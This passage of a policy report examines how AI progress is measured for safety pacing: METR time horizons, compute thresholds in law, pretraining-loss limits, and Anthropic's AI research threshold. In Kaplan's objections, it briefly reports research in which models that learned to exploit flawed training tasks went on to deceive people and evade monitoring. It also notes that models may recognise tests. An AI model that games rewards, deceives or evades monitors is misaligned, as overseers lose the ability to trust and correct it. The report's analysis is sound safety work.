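A third problem is the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's set had just 14 tasks in that range. Even after the January revision, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest take. Estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and sometimes by more than four.

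With so few long tasks, the fitted curve for a strong model depends heavily on its results on easy ones. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

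The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating the times humans need for the tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all models equally changes every horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler notes that the growth rate might be biased because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

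A reliable growth rate still doesn't justify a forecast for 2030. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of growth to the data and found that all four fit equally well. With steady exponential growth, models would reach a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the growth rate is rising, they could reach it as early as July 2028.

Other critics doubt that a unit on these scales always represents the same amount of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the same doubt about every measure of AI. A degree Celsius is the same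 size anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a point on a benchmark, or on Epoch's index, represents the same amount of capability everywhere on its scale. Without that evidence, a straight line on a chart of these scores may reflect the choice of scale as much as the models' progress.

Very long tasks may be different again. Cotra observes that people routinely divide a month's work among themselves but can't do the same with debugging one small fault. A year-long project may be many tasks of a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of any size by dividing them up, and going from 40 hours to 80 would matter far more than going from 20 to 40. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it.

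These objections seriously weaken claims such as "AI is improving exponentially". They matter less for a testing schedule, which only requires that recent growth, on whatever scale it is measured, is a fair guide to growth over the next few months.

### When one skill jumps

A smooth trend in general capability can hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. Epoch's index combines 41 benchmarks, so a model could become excellent at one and gain very little overall. A developer can cause such a narrow gain by training a model on specialised material, such as gene sequences.

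A dangerous skill can also improve suddenly without any special training, because a harmful task may have many steps and one failed step may end it. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A rise from 90% to 98% per step would look small on a question set, but it takes the complete attack from rarely succeeding to succeeding about half the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents can often recover from a failed step. The pattern is consistent with the results on AISI's Zero Energy network, where GPT-5.6 Sol never got in and GPT-6 Astra got in on every completed run.

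An index can help find skills that are stronger or weaker than a model's overall capability suggests. Epoch AI publishes the expected score on each benchmark for each index level, so an evaluator can compare it with the model's actual score. A model that is expected to get 40% on a hacking benchmark but gets 75% needs a full set of hacking tests, even if its index value is ordinary. For the same reason, a developer should plot a separate trend for each skill that appears in its threat models.

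### From a trend to a date

The time left before models reach a dangerous level is:

time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. Suppose experts expect serious harm once models can do hacking tasks that take people 80 hours, and a company's newest model has a horizon of 20 hours. The company then has a fourfold safety margin, or two doublings. That margin would last 14 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only 7.2 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

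The measurement may also be wrong. With an error typical of METR's estimates, the true horizon could be as high as 40 hours, which would leave only one doubling. The table shows both cases for the company's newest models, assuming they keep pace with the trend.

| Months since the test | Horizon if the measurement was right | Horizon if it was half the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
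| 3.6 | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| 6 | 63 hours | 127 hours |
| 7.2 | 80 hours | 160 hours |

A company that tests every six months would test just in time if its measurement was right. In the worse case, its models would pass the dangerous level after 3.6 months, 2.4 months before the next test. METR needs two weeks for a time horizon evaluation when things go reasonably well. If the company's test took that long and the safeguards then took two months to build, it would have had a dangerous model without adequate protection for almost five months.

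To avoid this, the company has to count back from the earliest plausible crossing. If that is 3.6 months away, and the safeguards take two months and the test takes two weeks, the company should start the next test within about five weeks. It should also use the fastest doubling time that the evidence supports, because wasting some money on an early test is better than risking having a dangerous model and no safeguards.

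METR's draft policy for less advanced developers requires a new test at least every six months. When horizons doubled every seven months, they grew by a factor of 1.8 between tests, and most safety margins were large enough to cover that growth. At the November rate, they grow by a factor of 3.2. Developers that chose a six-month interval because it seemed cautious in 2025 should probably halve it.

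Running the full tests every few weeks would be a heavy burden, but most of the work can take little effort. A company can run a few benchmarks each month on its newest model, including versions still in training, and calculate an index value. It can then run the full tests early if the index, or the score for any one dangerous skill, passes a level it set in advance.

The calculation applies to a company that keeps building new models. A model that is already public improves only as people find better tools and prompts for it, so its developer should base the schedule on past gains of that kind, not on the frontier trend. Nobody could have predicted the change on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from a smooth trend, so a developer should also run its hardest hacking tests on every major new model, even if the next scheduled test is months away.

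## Tracking capability by training compute and pretraining loss

Time horizons and capability indices both require a working model to test. By then the developer has usually spent most of the money and wants to sell the result. Two other measures come from training itself. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and the developer can track it during training. Neither measure needs new tasks, so better models don't make them obsolete as they do benchmarks. But the measures aren't tied to any particular harm, which limits their use in laws and agreements.

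### Compute thresholds in law

A rough calculation is enough to compare a planned model with a legal threshold. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 290 days.

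| | EU AI Act | California's Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | The model is a "frontier model" |
| What the developer must do | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model | Publish a transparency report before release and report critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million a year, also publish and follow a safety framework |
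| Flexibility | The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold | A state department must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions |

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

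Compute is a good first filter for choosing which models to evaluate because it is easy to check and hard to dispute. No regulator can run months of dangerous-capability evaluations on every model. A company can tell from its chip bookings whether it will cross a compute threshold, without having to interpret a term like "significant uplift". Large training runs also leave evidence, such as chip orders and electricity bills. More compute has generally made models more capable, so new dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first in the largest runs.

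The filter also excludes most developers. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, so a university group adapting someone else's model won't reach that scale unintentionally.

But a first filter should only decide which models get a closer look. The EU's law fits this better than California's because its threshold creates a presumption that either side can challenge. Under California's law, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

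### How better algorithms undermine a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's capability index, estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ 6ᵗ

A capability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later. The compute required would fall below California's threshold immediately and below the EU's after about 15 months. By the end of the two years, training on the same ten thousand chips would take eight days instead of 290.

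The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to train would still take about 2.8 × 10²⁵ two years later, ten times as much as under the estimate of sixfold a year.

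The slower figure is probably too low for the leading developers. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, and the leading developers have unpublished methods and data. Even so, a legislator setting a threshold that should still make sense in two years has to do so without knowing the right number to within a factor of ten.

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, so the law covers more developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Better algorithms also let more dangerous models stay under the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of these models, and lowering it would cover more of those developers.

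### Anthropic's models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the count includes the later stage of reinforcement learning.

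So most of a leading developer's models for the year fell below California's threshold. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the law if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. Vladimir_Nesov, a forum user who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But the law does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for a model under the threshold. A new company whose only model was as capable as a recent Claude Opus and trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under the law.

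The disclosure also weakens an argument against lower thresholds. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his point that leading models are associated with roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the threshold. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold, if they exceeded it at all. Sacks is right that compliance burdens small companies more, but legislators could give them lighter duties, as California does with its revenue test.

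Falling compute requirements threaten international agreements more than state laws. Under one proposal, Plan A, countries would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, so developers could safely publish their improvements in algorithms. backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train such a model, or soon will be. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and methods found since then are three times as efficient, training an equivalent model would still take 10²⁶ operations.

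Both of those numbers are guesses, and even if they are right, they leave little time. A secret project with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, which gives inspectors a fair chance to notice it. After another year of sixfold gains, it would need 48 days.

Regulators could supplement a compute threshold with a benchmark test. The law would cover any model that exceeds a certain amount of training compute or matches a named older model on a few cheap benchmarks. Developers run such benchmarks anyway, and matching the older model would indicate the same level of capability even as algorithms improve. However, a company would learn whether the law covers its model only after training it.

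### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers then hold back some text that the model has never seen and check how well it predicts that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, the developer looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

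loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

Here are two invented models, with each word as one token.

| Correct next word | Model A's probability | −ln | Model B's probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.30 | | 1.00 |

Model B has the lower loss because it gave the text a higher probability. A model that predicted every word correctly with certainty would have a loss of zero, but no model can do this because people could have written something else. Researchers also call loss log-perplexity.

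Loss can reflect a great deal of ability. For example, a model has to work out what a program does to predict its next line well. Small improvements that a pass-or-fail test can miss also continue to lower the loss, as long as models still make errors.

### A steeper fall in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same unseen text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

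This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because loss was a poor guide to progress even before the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from later stages of training.

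Capability indices, including Epoch AI's, also did not bend the way OpenAI's loss did. On 5 December, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a model taking a benchmark may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research.

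The steep part of the curve might also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. METR's lines bend at about the same time. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-back text is small.

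gw's account seems the likeliest explanation for much of the jump. It is only mildly reassuring, though, because models trained during a catch-up are as capable as any others with the same loss, and their developer still has to have safeguards ready for them.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published the data to support a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure of progress and to use it in shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. They could then agree on the next limit.

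His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that, at that point, current methods of checking models will work less well and models will be better at recognising tests. At a loss of 0.69, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o.

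The proposal addresses a weakness of capability thresholds, which developers can set only for dangers they have thought of. A limit on loss would slow development before anyone knew what new abilities to test for. But a loss of 0.69 doesn't correspond to any particular harm. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer that stopped at 0.70 could already have a dangerous model, or could be years away from building one.

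Per-token losses are hard to compare across companies, because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's system splits a passage into 130 tokens, another's splits it into 180, and their models predict the whole passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. The first company's average loss is 0.90 per token, and the second's is 0.65, which is already past Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit. Several OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are right, since the companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Agreeing on which text to use would take more work, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data, and OpenAI's private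 code is a poor choice for testing its rivals.

### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

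Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The losses in this table come from *Anthropic和OpenAI吵AI限速的事，本质上是在争啥呢？* (慢速开箱, 2026), a Chinese column about the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI over limiting the speed of AI development.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index |
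|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses but are 22 points apart on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140, according to 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

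This is Kaplan's most serious objection. A developer making an inability argument could not use a high loss to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model may have gained that ability later.

Kaplan's next objection is that companies could game the measure. By adjusting its training, a company could worsen its model's loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. A subtler trick would also work. If a symbol makes up one token in every 200, a company could train its model to give that symbol a probability of one in a billion. Each occurrence would add 20.7 to the total loss, so the average would rise by about 0.10.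 That would hide almost eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

An auditor who saw that one symbol accounted for the whole difference would catch this. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to recover whatever the company might have hidden. They think auditors would detect obvious cheating. Honest changes are harder to deal with. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons and get a worse loss as a result. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to game than most plausible alternatives, which seems fair, since a company can also make a model do badly on a hacking test.

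Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. If a practice task's grading is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. Anthropic's 2025 research found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. Anthropic now trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

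Companies already have reason to do as much reinforcement learning as is profitable, so a limit on pretraining loss might not change their plans completely. But they would probably shift the chips they could no longer use for larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore also need a rule for reinforcement learning, such as outside checks of the practice environments.

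### Combining measures

Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine this with Dario Amodei's idea that a company wait for a period after it finishes training a new frontier model before using that model to develop stronger AI.

Two limits would have worked better than one on the models in the table. If developers had agreed to stop at either a loss of 0.89 or an index score of 145, they would have stopped at both GPT-4.5 and o3. But the index score is available only after training, so a combined limit gives less warning than loss alone. A model's ability to evade monitoring is also much harder to measure than its loss, especially if the model recognises the test, and Pachocki expects that problem to grow.

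### Limiting research instead of models

Any limit on finished models leaves companies free to keep improving their methods. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, call the resulting stock of unused discoveries an overhang. If algorithms improved sixfold during a one-year limit, a company that then abandoned the limit could train a model as though it had six times as much compute. Someone could also steal the discoveries in the meantime.

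Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the computing that companies devote to making AI more capable. Each company would log all its computing work, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data. It would then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. In their example, the limit cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's computing, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

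This avoids most of the overhang in algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test new ideas. The company also still has a product to sell, which should make the limit easier to accept. But Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit creates its own overhang, because the company could quickly switch its chips back to research if the agreement collapsed.

A limit on the share of computing also weakens as the company buys more chips, so a lasting agreement would have to limit the amount of computing instead. Once the company has 3.3 times as much computing, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. If its computing doubles every year, that takes about 21 months.

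The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Work on monitoring a model may also teach the company how to train a better one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much than too little, but they reject the simplest rule, which is to count everything an AI company does, because it would also restrict safety research and public access. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures.

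### Disclosing how companies use their computing

Companies could start by publishing the figures without limiting anything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. It includes a snapshot of all three measures at Anthropic and says outside evaluators will monitor them.

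Disclosure doesn't slow anyone down, but negotiators who want to cut research computing from 66% to 20% need to know the current figure. A company that has published its figures for a year will also find it harder to reclassify its research when a limit arrives. Anthropic's snapshot is voluntary. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies put the figures in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement has more serious consequences.

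### The AI Futures Project's verdict

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of OpenAI's idea, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They judge that it would be good, "but less good than other pacing proposals". Delay would be valuable even if companies caught up afterwards, unless the harm from faster progress later outweighed the benefit of the extra time. They are not very worried about the difficulty of comparing loss across companies, because a third party could assemble a shared set of test text. They also don't mind that loss has no link to particular dangers, because they think AI development should slow down now. The lack of a link is a much bigger problem for anyone who doesn't share that view.

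Apart from the overhang, their main worry is that a company might turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, and that this system could then find ways to build stronger AI despite the limit. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research on algorithms, and they note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company has complied. Thomas Larsen also co-wrote the plan to limit research computing, so the comparison is not neutral. But Kaplan makes the same objection about later training, and the figures for o3 support it.

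Many of these problems come from using loss as a limit on competitors, but a single developer can already use it as an early warning. Suppose its last fully tested model had a loss of 0.80. The developer could decide in advance to test the unfinished successor for dangerous capabilities as soon as its loss falls below 0.77. It would be comparing its own models on its own text, so differences in tokenization wouldn't matter unless it changed its tokenizer. It would also gain nothing by manipulating the measurement. It would still have to repeat the tests after reinforcement learning.

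## A worked example: the AI research threshold in 2026

Every safety margin depends on an assumed rate of progress. In the earlier example, a company's models were two doublings below a dangerous level and would reach it in 7.2 months. If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, the models would reach it in 3.6 months, but testing them and building safeguards may take as long as before. An AI system that speeds up AI research therefore shortens the time to every other capability threshold, even if it can't break into a network or help anyone make a weapon. The effect could compound, because better models would speed up the research that produces their successors.

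Anthropic has a capability threshold for this ability, and in November 2026 it decided that the threshold had been met. The decision is unusually well documented, partly because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors.

### Four wordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely. It crossed the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the combined effect of growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. Anthropic could rule out both by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. It promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show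 that the model was far enough below it.

The software tasks soon became too easy for new models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, which was sensible because less then depended on whether a model had crossed the threshold. It dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after the Opus 4.6 statement.

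| Version | Anthropic's threshold | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 (lower threshold) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Research tasks, and staff who judge whether the model could do the job |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could fit two years' worth of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | An estimate of how much one model would speed up research, compared with a fixed period |
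| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, plausibly because of automation | Tests of models for the first condition; for the second, the company's rate of progress and an estimate of the rate without AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best earlier run of at least three model generations without much help from AI | The same, plus a record of how fast earlier models improved |

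Readers could take the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) to mean either that AI doubles researchers' productivity or that it doubles the rate of AI progress, and the second is much harder to achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the second meaning. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gain, which is 81-fold, in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient that year, which would normally take three years.

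Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone don't speed up the work proportionally. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter about equally. Progress on algorithms then grows with the square root of labour:

overall speed-up = (1 + √productivity gain) ÷ 2

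This formula assumes, as in Anthropic's example, that computing and algorithms normally contribute equally.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed of progress on algorithms | Speed of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Depending on how the February wording is read, a company would have crossed the threshold either when its progress was 20% faster or when its researchers were about nine times as productive.

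Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added the comparison with past progress. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year at their fastest before AI helped much. The company then runs short of chips and would manage only 5 points a year without AI, but with AI it still manages 10. It would have met the April threshold, because 10 is twice 5, but it does not meet the July one. Anthropic made the change because such a trend might continue at the same pace, while the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable, although the company in the example relies on AI for half its progress, and its managers may understand much less of the work than they used to. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

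### Could a model replace the researchers?

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that AI cannot yet replace researchers. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6. The survey had faults, and METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. The April wording covers that possibility.

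In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its ability. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it also chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

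For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and, separately, whether AI had already accelerated that research while Anthropic was building the model. A company could answer yes to the second question even if no single model could replace its staff, because many useful tools together can greatly speed up a research team.

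METR (2026) then examined Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this finding mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic published them with the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

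### Lines of code and staff estimates

Anthropic has much more evidence that AI speeds up its researchers, but little of it measures the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since more code is not always better code.

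Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold figure implies for researchers' effective output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double that output in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. Even if he is right, a twofold gain corresponds to only about 20% faster progress in the table above.

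People's own estimates are higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay considers this very unlikely. Cotra says that by November, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

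In a broader survey by METR (2026), the answer depended heavily on the question. Participants' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they said it raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. People often use the saved time for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR also found tentative reasons to think participants overstated their gains. Staff estimates can show that AI is helping, but they are too unreliable to show whether progress has doubled.

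### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the company's progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

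METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. It compares score growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
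| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Including newer internal models raised the main estimate of the acceleration to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate. Without access to the internal models, outsiders would probably have noticed the change later.

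METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant to another part of the threshold, which requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

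The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle the argument.

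AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's conclusion is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks, the kind models do best. Progress on work that requires judgement may not have sped up as much.

### Twice as fast as what?

METR's figure of 1.9 is close to the threshold's 2, but the two have different baselines. METR used the average pace over 19 months. The July wording uses the fastest pace over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would now be without AI.

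Suppose the average pace in METR's baseline period was 10 points a year, so the current pace is 19. If the fastest run of three generations reached 12 points a year, the current pace is only 1.6 times that. But AI may already have been helping in 2025. If it contributed 1 of the 10 points, the pace without AI was 9, and the current pace is 2.1 times that. So the same measurement can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the baseline. The baseline in the February wording, 2018 to 2024, would have given yet another result, since it shares only ten months with METR's.

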